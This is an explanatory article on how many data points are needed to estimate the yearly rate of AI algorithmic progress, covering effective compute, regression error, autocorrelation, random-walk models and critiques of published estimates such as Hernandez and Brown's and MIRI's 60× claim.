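# How many data points are needed to infer a rate of software progress in AI

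## What is a rate of software progress, and what counts as a data point?

AI software progress, which many authors call algorithmic progress, is the fall in the training compute needed to produce a model of a given ability as algorithms, data and training methods improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers usually state the pace as a single yearly rate. "3× per year" means that achieving the same result takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier.

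A forecaster who assumes a higher rate will expect human-level AI sooner, because developers will need less hardware to build it. The rate also governs how fast capabilities spread. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' power to restrain AI, argues that a legal limit on training compute must be lowered as efficiency improves, and that it stops working once dangerous models fit on unmonitored hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers AI speeding up its own research and attributes 45% of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration to the pace of efficiency gains, more than to all the other inputs combined.

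Suppose a new model matches an older one with a fifth of the training compute. The implied rate of progress is 5× per year if the older model came out a year earlier, 2.2× if it came out two years earlier, and 25× if it came out six months earlier. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Continued for twelve months, that pace would be 5 to the twelfth power, or about 240 million times per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give this calculation as a warning in a footnote to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The arithmetic is correct, but a gap between two models does not establish a rate for the whole field.

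An earlier pair of data points has a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI retrained its Dota-playing system, OpenAI Five, and after two months matched the old performance with a fifth of the compute, a doubling of efficiency every 25 days. Hernandez and Brown (2020) list this case with a caveat in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Because the period was short and the gain came mostly from one research group, they assign it to a different regime from the trends that a large research community produces over years.

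### A shift of the curve

If we plot capability against training compute for models trained with the same recipe, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the models lie roughly along a rising line. Each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Better software moves the line to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute saved at a fixed capability, and the vertical distance is the capability gained at a fixed amount of compute.

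Ho and colleagues write the line as

C = k · ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. If better methods raise b by Δb, a developer can reach the old capability with less compute, by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The paper estimates k at about 0.17 from three families of Meta's Llama models and finds b rising by about 0.30 a year among models that set capability records. That gives e^(0.30/0.17), or about 6× per year. A small k makes the exponent large, so an error in k passes straight into the rate.

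Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as those of the reference year counts as 5 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown used the idea to ask how much compute it would take to scale up the models of 2012 to later capabilities, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute used in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

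Nobody observes the efficiency factor directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not account for, which economists credit to technology. Software progress is likewise the capability growth that compute does not explain, so any error in the compute figures becomes an error in the estimate of software progress.

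All this assumes that the line keeps its slope as it moves. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) give reason to doubt that. They compare the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI reports in his essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the transformer's advantage is 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. When the slope changes like this, "a fifth of the compute" is true at only one scale of training, so a rate of progress has to be stated for a particular scale.

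### One rate in several forms

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by the same factor every year, it follows an exponential curve:

F(t) = F₀ · 10^(−rt), and so log₁₀ F(t) = log₁₀ F₀ − r·t

That is a straight line with slope −r on a logarithmic scale, which is why the literature fits lines to logarithms. The rate r is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The yearly factor is 10^r, and the halving time in months is 3.6/r, since a halving is 0.30 orders of magnitude and a year has twelve months. A rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude per year is about 3.2× per year, with a halving time of about 7 months.

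| Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly factor | Halving time | Time to reach a fifth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2× | 12 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 7.2 months | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 10× | 3.6 months | 8.4 months |
| 1.5 | 32× | 2.4 months | 5.6 months |

A rate of software progress can be reported as the time it takes required compute to halve or effective compute to double, and the two times are equal. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that effective compute doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5× per year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that required compute halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8× per year and is the source of the familiar "3× per year".

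Yearly factors can be misleading to compare. The gaps from 3× to 10× and from 30× to 100× are both about half an order of magnitude, though the second looks much larger. Errors in compute also tend to be proportional (for example, an estimate may be off by a factor of two), so logarithms are the right form for comparing estimates and for working out how precisely a few points determine a slope.

### What a data point needs

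To enter such a fit, a model needs an estimate of its training compute, a measure of its capability and a release date.

Compute is often the hardest figure to find. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers of leading models often publish neither number. Even for the older, more open literature, the 2024 study of language models could use only about 60% of the more than 400 models it collected, because the rest lacked necessary details. Public figures are even scarcer for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions.

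The measured rate also depends on whether a model's compute includes the training of any model it learned from. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. DistilBERT looks like a thirtyfold software gain if a dataset lists it as an ordinary model, because its compute figure then excludes BERT's training.

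A benchmark measures capability with a fixed set of scored test questions, and it separates models only while they are neither very bad at it nor nearly perfect. Hernandez and Brown noted in 2020 that this period was getting shorter. Machines took 15 years to reach human level on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 7 years on the photographs of ImageNet and 9 months on the language tasks of GLUE. Epoch AI now puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. A data series based on a single benchmark therefore tends to end just as it becomes long enough to be useful.

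Release dates are mostly public, but a date only helps if there are other models of the same capability to compare, and there are few of these. Ho and colleagues assembled 179 models, then grouped those with known compute into bands of similar capability to see how compute fell within each. The bands they report held between 6 and 12 models. They were also fairly wide. Each spanned 0.3 capability units, which corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute at the paper's value of k, so two models in one band could differ by the factor of five in the opening example with no software progress between them.

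Only some of the models that reach the same performance level show how far the compute requirement has fallen. Hernandez and Brown, for example, measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Most designs did not set a new efficiency record, so the trend excludes them. The designs that did were GoogLeNet (4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet), MobileNet (11 times), two versions of ShuffleNet (21 and 25 times) and EfficientNet (44 times). Including AlexNet, this gave Hernandez and Brown six data points over seven years, from which they calculated that efficiency doubled every 16 months.

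Each of the six is itself an estimate. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30× instead of 44×, according to the paper. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, a routine setting, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs by a factor of 2 to 4.

Even with perfect measurements, models released at the same time would differ a good deal in efficiency. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted benchmark scores of 809 language models to training compute, release period and developer. After accounting for these factors, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still needed 41 times less compute than models at the 10th. Some of that spread comes from specialisation, and some may be noise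 in the scores. A fivefold saving between two arbitrary models is therefore unremarkable, and it is weak evidence of progress over time unless both models set records when they were released.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

The AlexNet series measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. We can observe this because the old model and its more efficient successors all exist. Frontier progress is how much better software contributes to capabilities that no earlier model had. Measuring it requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach those capabilities, and usually no one has run that experiment. Hernandez and Brown guess that DQN, an early game-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players. A series that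 starts with AlphaGo omits that gain because it happened before the first data point. Hernandez and Brown therefore think their own figure understates progress.

Catch-up progress can also be faster than progress at the frontier. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. It reduces the compute needed to match what that model can already do, but, as Ho points out, it does not let a developer who has already trained models with up to 10^25 FLOP reach new capabilities with another 10^25 FLOP.

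Data from Mertens and colleagues, covering October 2022 to March 2025, show how much the two can differ. The least compute that a major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell about 50-fold. The compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and in their regression compute accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance. The 50-fold fall is relevant to someone worried about how soon a dangerous capability will take little compute, but it does not show how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

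A "frontier" model can mean one with the highest capability at release or one with the best software for its compute. The choice changes the estimated rate of progress even within one dataset. Ho, Denain and colleagues get about 6× per year using the first definition and about 9× using the second.

### Capability indices and what they leave in

One of two long series often used in arguments about the pace of AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has a capability. A model's expected score is 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Benchmarks that share some models can be placed on one scale, so an old model and a new one can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.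 Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires at least four benchmark scores in the informative middle range for each model and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

A model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli cites a doubling time of four to seven months for leading models on METR's software and research tasks. In the Rosetta Stone paper, capability on the scale behind the ECI accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two series move closely together.

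Neither measures software progress, because both rise when developers simply use more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year. A doubling time for the time horizon is therefore not a halving time for compute, though the two are easy to confuse when both are given in months.

A capability series combined with compute data yields a software rate, but that rate depends on the compute estimates. Ho and colleagues find record capability rising by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. Given their k, effective compute growing 26× a year would produce that rise. Dividing by the 5× yearly growth in actual compute leaves about 5× a year for software, close to the paper's own 6×. If the record-setting models' compute had grown only 3× a year, the same capability trend would imply nearly 9×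 a year for software.

One can also compare models trained with nearly equal compute, where any rise in capability must come from something else. If compute is known to have grown steadily, a bend in the ECI or time horizon trend is some evidence that software progress has sped up or slowed down. Without any compute figures, the series shows how fast AI is improving but not how much of the improvement comes from software.

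## How precisely can a few points fix a rate?

A researcher can estimate the rate from a handful of equally capable models by fitting a line to the logarithms of their training compute. The standard method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points.

Another handful of models from the same years would give a somewhat different slope. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a line fitted by least squares it is

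SE = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is a model's release date in years, t̄ is the average release date and Σ adds up the squared differences over all the models. The noise, σ, is the typical vertical distance (the standard deviation) of a point from the true line, in orders of magnitude. It covers errors in the compute estimates, errors in the capability scores, and real differences in efficiency between models of the same date. The sum under the root grows as the dates spread out, because a point far from the average date has more leverage on the slope than a point near it.

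For n evenly spaced points over a span of T years, the sum is

Σ(t − t̄)² = T² · n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1))

When n is large, this is close to T²n/12, so the standard error is about 3.5σ/(T√n). Doubling the span halves the error, and achieving the same reduction without extending the span takes four times as many points.

With two points, the formula gives a standard error only if σ is already known. Researchers normally estimate σ from the distances between the points and the fitted line, but a line fitted to two points passes through both, so those distances are zero however noisy the data are. Fitting a line estimates two quantities, its height and its slope, which leaves n − 2 degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for estimating σ, so three points leave only one.

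A 95% confidence interval for the slope is the fitted slope plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the noise level being an estimate. It is 12.7 with one degree of freedom and 3.18 with three, and it approaches 1.96 as the degrees of freedom increase. This interval is valid if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

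### Three, five, eight and twenty points

The table assumes noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of two in compute), a span of two years, and a true rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude per year (3.2×). These inputs are invented for illustration, and the results are calculated from the formulas rather than taken from any study. The table also assumes that the fitted slope and the estimated noise happen to equal the true values.

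| Evenly spaced points over 2 years | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval (orders of magnitude per year) | As a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 12.7 | 0.5 ± 2.7 | 0.006× to 1,600× |
| 5 | 0.19 | 3.18 | 0.5 ± 0.60 | 0.8× to 13× |
| 8 | 0.16 | 2.45 | 0.5 ± 0.40 | 1.3× to 7.9× |
| 20 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 0.5 ± 0.23 | 1.9× to 5.4× |

Five points over two years cannot rule out a factor below 1×, even though the true rate is above 3×. A factor below 1× would mean that software got worse, so the same capability took more compute each year. Twenty points rule this out but are consistent with both 2× and 5×.

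The interval shrinks more than fourfold between three points and five, mostly because five points give a better estimate of the noise. The standard error of the slope only falls from 0.21 to 0.19. With three evenly spaced points, the middle one falls on the average date, so it doesn't affect the fitted slope and only helps estimate the noise. If the researcher knew σ from other data, three points would give ±0.42, a narrower interval than five points give when the noise is unknown.

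Three points also give a poor estimate of the noise. The estimate will be less than half the true value about 38% of the time, and less than a tenth of it about 8% of the time. So even if three models lie almost perfectly on a line, that is not much reason to trust the slope. With five points, the estimate will still be less than half the true value about 14% of the time.

A factor of two (σ = 0.3) may be a reasonable amount of noise for a series of models that set efficiency records, since these should scatter less than the whole population, but it would be optimistic for models picked at random. Mertens and colleagues' 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models of the same period corresponds to a σ of about 0.63, if the spread is normal on a logarithmic scale. With that much noise, every interval in the table would be about twice as wide on that scale, and five points would give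 0.2× to 58×.

### Span counts for more than number

If the same five points cover four years instead of two, the standard error halves to 0.095 and the interval becomes 0.5 ± 0.30, or 1.6× to 6.3× per year. The researcher would need 12 or 13 points to get an interval that narrow from two years of data. So when a series is short, adding one comparable model from two years earlier can narrow the interval more than adding several from the past few months.

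The old model has to be measured carefully, though. Suppose a series has one old model and four recent ones, released 0, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 years from the start. The formula gives a standard error of 0.18, slightly better than for five evenly spaced points. But the slope now depends almost entirely on the old model. If that model's compute estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the slope moves by 0.16 orders of magnitude per year, and a rate of 3.2× appears as 2.2× or 4.6×. The fit would not reveal the mistake, because the line follows the old point so closely that only about 1% of the error shows up as a distance between them.

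The choice of fitting method also matters more over a short span. Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences*, studied temperature trends in the upper air, where the satellite record began only in 1979. They compared least squares with a method that minimises the absolute distances from the line and so gives less weight to outliers. The two methods generally agreed to within 0.05 °C per decade over 1959–1996, but over 1979–1993 they differed by more than 0.10 °C per decade in the lower atmosphere and more than 0.15 °C per decade in the lower stratosphere.

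In the stratosphere, the cause was largely two volcanic eruptions, El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991, which each warmed it for a year or two. Pinatubo came near the end of the shorter record, where an outlier has the most leverage, and weakened the least-squares cooling trend. When Santer and colleagues left out the seasons after both eruptions, the cooling trends became stronger in virtually every dataset and the two methods' estimates mostly moved closer together. An unusual model near the end of a short software series has the same leverage on the estimated rate of progress.

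### When neighbouring points err together

The formulas so far assume that each point's error is independent, but errors in AI data are often shared. If nobody has published how much compute a new style of post-training takes, compute estimates for all the models that use it will probably be too low. Models trained with the same recipe may all do unusually well on one benchmark. Neighbouring points then fall on the same side of the true line, and the run looks like a trend.

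Autocorrelation is this tendency of neighbours to err in the same direction. Its strength, ρ, is the correlation between one point's error and the next one's, from 0 for none to nearly 1 for errors that barely change. The tutorial *Accounting for Autocorrelation* gives the usual correction, which replaces the number of points with a smaller effective sample size:

n* = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The reduced number then replaces n in both the standard error and the degrees of freedom. The correction applies to "red noise", in which each error is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a new random part.

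At ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size n* is a third of n, so the twenty points over two years in the worked example are equivalent to about 6.7 independent points. The standard error rises by a factor of √3 and the multiplier rises to about 2.6, which widens the interval from ±0.23 to about ±0.50. The interval then runs from 1× to 10× per year, about as wide as six independent points would give.

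Short series give much less precise estimates. Five points at ρ = 0.25 have an effective size of three, which leaves one degree of freedom and an interval of about ±3 orders of magnitude per year. At ρ = 0.5 the effective size is 1.7, which is less than the two parameters of a line, so no confidence interval exists.

A short series may need correcting for autocorrelation even if a test finds none. Penn State's *Review of Basic Statistical Analysis Methods for Analyzing Data* recommends the correction when the measured autocorrelation is statistically significant, which for a series of 100 points means above 0.17. This threshold is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the series length, so it is about 0.4 for twenty points and about 0.75 for five. A series of five could easily pass the test with enough autocorrelation to make its interval meaningless.

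Correcting for autocorrelation can matter a lot, as Santer and colleagues found with temperature series from 1979–1993. Each series had 60 seasonal values, far more than most series of AI models, but after their preferred adjustment, virtually none of the individual trends differed significantly from zero.

### How many years it takes to detect a trend

Environmental scientists often have to plan a monitoring programme before they have any data, so they ask how many years of measurements they will need to detect a trend of a given size. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) gives a formula for this, which follows almost directly from the slope error above.

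With monthly data there are 12T points in T years. The sum of squared dates is then about T²·12T/12, or T³, and the standard error is σ/T^1.5. Autocorrelation multiplies it by √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is the effective-sample correction again. Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as detected when the estimate is more than twice its standard error. For that to happen with 90% probability, the true trend r has to be about 3.3 standard errors from zero: 2 to reach the threshold and about 1.3 more as a margin for bad luck. Solving for the number of years Y gives

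Y = [3.3 · (σ/r) · √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))]^(2/3)

One of their examples is a trend of 0.5% per year in data that vary by 10% from month to month. Detecting it takes 16.3 years without autocorrelation and 23.4 years with an autocorrelation of ρ = 0.5, so ignoring that autocorrelation would underestimate the time needed by about seven years.

AI developers release record-setting models less than once a month, so for f models a year, σ in the formula becomes σ√(12/f). With three models a year and the noise and rate from the worked example, detecting any progress at all takes about 2.5 years, or 3.6 years if the errors of neighbouring models are correlated at 0.5. Both times are a little too short, because a threshold of two standard errors is too low for so few points.

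Hardly anyone doubts that software progress exists, but forecasters disagree about whether it is 3× or 10× a year. The same formula applies if r is the difference between the two candidate rates. Distinguishing 3.2× from 10×, a difference of 0.5 orders of magnitude per year, again takes 2.5 to 3.6 years. Distinguishing 3.2× from 5×, a difference of 0.2, takes about 4.6 years and 14 models with independent errors, or 6.7 years and 20 models at ρ = 0.5.

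The answer depends heavily on ρ, which is hard to estimate. Weatherhead and colleagues say that a few years of data are enough to estimate σ fairly well, but that estimating ρ takes significantly longer. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years. If the estimate of ρ uses only two years of monthly data, the 95% interval around that figure is 9 to 20 years. With five years of data, it is still about 11 to 17 years.

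A sudden jump in the level of a series also delays detection of a trend, in some cases by 50% or more, because the analyst has to estimate the size of the jump from the same data as the slope. In environmental monitoring, a new instrument can cause such a jump. The equivalent in AI would be switching to a new benchmark or a new method of estimating compute halfway through the series.

### Progress as a random walk

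Both the basic formula and its autocorrelated version describe a fixed line with errors around it, so the series should return to the line after an unusually good model. But progress may not follow a fixed line. If researchers find an important method early, later models can all use it, and the whole future path shifts.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe the falling costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels in this way. They use a random walk with drift:

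y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + e(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or average change per year, and e(t) is the random shock in year t, with standard deviation K. The value in year t is y(0) + μt plus the sum of all the shocks so far. Every past shock therefore still affects the current value of a random walk, whereas in the fixed-line model only the latest error does.

The natural estimate of the drift is the average of the yearly changes:

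μ̂ = [(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (y_T − y_(T−1))] / T = (y_T − y₀)/T

The estimate is the average of T changes, so all the values between the first and last cancel. It equals the slope of a straight line from the first point to the last, which generally differs from the regression slope (Nau, 2014, *Notes on the random walk model*). The changes are independent, each with standard deviation K, so the standard error of the estimate is K/√T.

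More frequent observations over the same period do not make the estimate of the rate more precise. Quarterly data have four times as many steps, but each step has half the standard deviation, because variances add up over the year. The error of the drift per quarter is then (K/2)/√(4T), or K/(4√T). Multiplying by four to get the error of the yearly rate gives K/√T again. The extra points do improve the estimate of K, which makes the multiplier in the confidence interval smaller.

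Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond find that faster progress comes with larger shocks. If AI software progresses at 0.5 orders of magnitude per year, their two fitted curves imply K values of 0.24 and 0.39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since none of the 53 technologies is AI software and even the fastest, DNA sequencing, improved more slowly than that. A value of 0.3 lies between the two estimates and makes comparison with the earlier example easy.

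The table compares the two models' 95% half-widths, in orders of magnitude per year. The calculations are again illustrative, and use σ = 0.3 for the fixed line and K = 0.3 for the random walk.

| Data | Fixed line, independent errors | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points over 2 years | ±0.60 | ±0.68 |
| 8 points over 2 years | ±0.40 | ±0.52 |
| 20 points over 2 years | ±0.23 | ±0.45 |
| Unlimited points over 2 years | approaches 0 | ±0.42 |
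| 5 points over 4 years | ±0.30 | ±0.48 |

With five points, the two models give intervals of similar width, because both have to estimate the size of the shocks or errors from very little data. At twenty points, the random-walk interval is nearly twice as wide as the other model's, and adding more points barely narrows it.

A drift can remain uncertain even after decades of data. In Nau's stock-market data, the S&P 500 index of American shares rose by an average of 0.57% a month from 1950 to 2009, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. Even with 714 monthly values, the 95% interval for the average is about 0.26% to 0.88% a month, or roughly 3% to 11% a year. Using daily prices over the same period would leave the interval almost unchanged.

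AI software improves much faster than share prices do, relative to its likely shocks, so estimating its drift should take fewer years of data. DNA sequencing is a closer comparison. Farmer and Lafond have 13 yearly values for its cost, which fell by a geometric average of 2.3× per year, with shocks almost as large as the yearly fall on a log scale. The formula above gives a 95% interval of 1.4× to 3.9× per year, even after more than a decade of very rapid progress. Transistor costs fell more smoothly, and with 38 years of data the interval is only 1.5× to 1.8×.

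Farmer and Lafond find that real shocks also tend to be correlated from one year to the next. In a long series, the correlation that best fits their data would make the error in the estimated drift about 1.4 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated shocks.

### Which model suits software progress

The random walk seems to describe the software itself better. A published training method stays available, so if it arrives a year early, the next year need not be slower to compensate. Progress may still return partly to a trend, because several groups are often close to the same discovery. An early find may then bring forward progress that was coming anyway and leave less for the next year. But this would weaken a shock's effect on later years without eliminating it, unless nearly every breakthrough were about to happen regardless.

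A statistical test is unlikely to settle whether shocks persist. Farmer and Lafond often have only 15 or 20 points per series, and they consider most of their series much too short for the standard tests. Most series of AI models are no longer than theirs. Farmer and Lafond favour the random walk partly because it forecasts better.

A wrong guess about one model's compute does not make the next model more efficient, so measurement errors are better treated as scatter around a fixed line, whether or not they are autocorrelated. A realistic series of AI models is probably a random walk that researchers observe with measurement noise.

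If the researcher compares g models released close together at the start with g models released close together at the end, the error of the rate is approximately

SE = √(K²/T + 2σ²/(gT²))

The K²/T under the root comes from random variation in progress over the period, and extra models do not reduce it. The rest comes from measurement error and shrinks as g grows. If K and σ are both known to be 0.3, one model at each end of a two-year period gives ±0.59 orders of magnitude per year. Five at each end give ±0.46, and adding more models cannot bring it below ±0.42. A single pair of models four years apart gives ±0.36, which is better than any number of models within two years.

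The number of points needed therefore depends on what the claim is about. For a claim about how far the compute requirement actually fell between 2024 and 2026, only measurement noise matters, because the luck of those two years is part of the fall being measured. Five models at each end give the average yearly fall to within ±0.19, and more models would narrow that range. A forecaster who wants to project the underlying rate forward has to treat that luck as error too, which widens the range from the same ten models to ±0.46. Narrowing it to ±0.2, which would distinguish 3.2× from anything below 2× or above 5×, takes more than eight and a half years of data, however many models there are.

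## What happens when a rate is fitted to a handful of models?

Hernandez and Brown estimated that efficiency doubled every 16 months. This is one of the best-known early estimates of software progress, and it comes from six image classifiers. The two researchers measured 16 designs from 2012 to 2019, mostly by retraining the models themselves, and only these six set efficiency records. Two of the others, VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy.

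OpenAI published a date for each of the six models, so we can check how precise the rate is. A least-squares line through them has a slope of 0.23 orders of magnitude, or 1.7×, per year. The points typically lie within a factor of 1.2 of the line, and the 95% interval for the rate is 1.5× to 1.9× per year, or a halving time of 13 to 20 months. Six points can therefore give a fairly narrow range if they cover seven years and one team measures them all in the same way.

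That interval assumes a fixed line with independent errors. If progress is a random walk, the same six points give an interval of 0.9× to 3.3× per year. This range is so much wider mainly because ShuffleNet came out eleven weeks after MobileNet and needed about half the compute. Those two models alone would imply a rate of roughly 20× per year.

Hernandez and Brown list the small number of data points first among the study's major limitations, but they worry mostly that even a well-measured rate for one image benchmark may not apply to other AI tasks. They also tried a second accuracy level, that of ResNet-50, and found a similar doubling time of 17 months. However, that figure comes from only two models. The later one belongs to the EfficientNet family, which also ends the AlexNet series, so the two results are less independent than they look.

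### From 80 language models to seven

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies a similar method to language models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The author, Aaron Scher, took training compute from Epoch AI's database, mostly leaving out the estimates that Epoch AI considers least certain. For capability he used the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. His method has four steps:

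1. Choose a capability level, such as an index score of 20, and take every model that scores at least that much.
2. Put the models in order of release. Keep the first one, and then each later model that took less compute to train than all the models before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the remaining models' compute. Its downward slope is the rate for that level.
4. Repeat this for other levels and combine the slopes.

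| Minimum score | Models | Record-setters | First and last record | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 1.20 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 1.85 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 1.04 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 0.93 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 2.32 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17× |
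| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 1.41 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 0.32 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 1.05 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 0.75 | 5.7× |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | Sep 2025 | – | – |

At the lowest level, seven of the 80 models set a record, and no level has more than eight record-setters. The rows also overlap, because a model that scores 45 counts at every lower level too, so one very efficient model can set the record in several rows. GPT-4 begins the first four series, and five series end on the same day, 10 September 2025. The twelve slopes therefore contain much less information than twelve independent measurements would.

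Scher reports a median slope of 1.21 orders of magnitude per year, or 16×. He also takes a weighted average, using his own judgement to give less weight to the two lowest levels and none to those from 50 up. This average is 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

Most of the difference between the two summaries comes from the row for a score of 45. Without it, the weighted average would be 1.39 orders of magnitude per year, or about 25×. The median would barely change, because it depends only on the middle slopes, not on how extreme the others are.

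### Six models in seven months

The series for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and ends less than seven months later. Over that time the fitted line falls about 300-fold. At that pace, it would fall 30,000-fold in a full year.

Part of the fall came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a week after Grok 3. It was in the same capability range, but its estimated training compute was much lower. The two developers' models differed in efficiency, and the less efficient one happened to come out first. As Scher points out, software did not improve by an order of magnitude that week. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out a week earlier, Grok 3 would not have been in the series.

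Only three score levels have records spanning more than two years, and these give much lower rates of 8.6×, 11× and 16× per year. Even these may be too high at the lower scores. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to reach 5, 15 or 20. It probably was the first to reach 20, but weaker models that used less compute had very likely reached 5 before it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, came out in November 2022 and scores 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. Starting with GPT-4 therefore overstates the compute needed for a score of 5 in early 2023, and so overstates the later fall. This makes the 8.6× rate for a score of 20 the best supported in the table, with eight record-setting models over 28 months.

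Scher also repeated the analysis with stricter and looser rules about which compute estimates to accept:

| | Confident estimates only | Confident and likely (main result) | All estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 | 3.2× | 16× | 17× |
| Score of 15 | 33× | 11× | 11× |
| Score of 20 | 40× | 8.6× | 8.6× |
| Score of 50 | 2.1× | 2.1× | 2.65 × 10^16 |
| Median | 13× | 16× | 70× |
| Weighted average | 47× | 57× | 55× |

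The strictest rule excludes GPT-4. The series for a score of 5 then starts four months later with a different model, and its rate falls from 16× to 3.2×. The series for scores of 15 and 20 become more than a year shorter, and their rates rise three- to fivefold. The loosest rule includes Grok 4. The series for a score of 50 then has three record-setting models in nine weeks and a rate of 26 quadrillion× per year.

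The weighted average looks stable across the three columns, partly because Scher gave no weight to the levels that Grok 4 disrupts. The median is less stable here because it can absorb one or two absurd slopes, but there are five when Grok 4 is included.

### Why record-setters exaggerate the rate

The least compute anyone has used to reach a given level of performance can only fall or stay the same over time. So a line fitted to the record-setting models always shows progress, even if there is none.

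Suppose that 80 models reach some level over 2.4 years and that software does not improve at all. Their training compute still varies, say with a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude, the spread that Mertens and colleagues' data imply for models of the same period. The first model automatically sets a record for the lowest compute, the second has a one in two chance of setting a new one, the third one in three, and so on. These chances add up to about five record-setters among the 80 models, not far below the seven that Scher found. The lowest of the 80 would be about 1.5 orders of magnitude below the average, which over 2.4 years looks like progress of about 4× per year.

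The effect is much stronger over a short span. Fifteen models with the same spread would lower the record by about 1.1 orders of magnitude through luck alone. Over the seven months covered by the series for a score of 45, that drop would look like progress of 90× per year.

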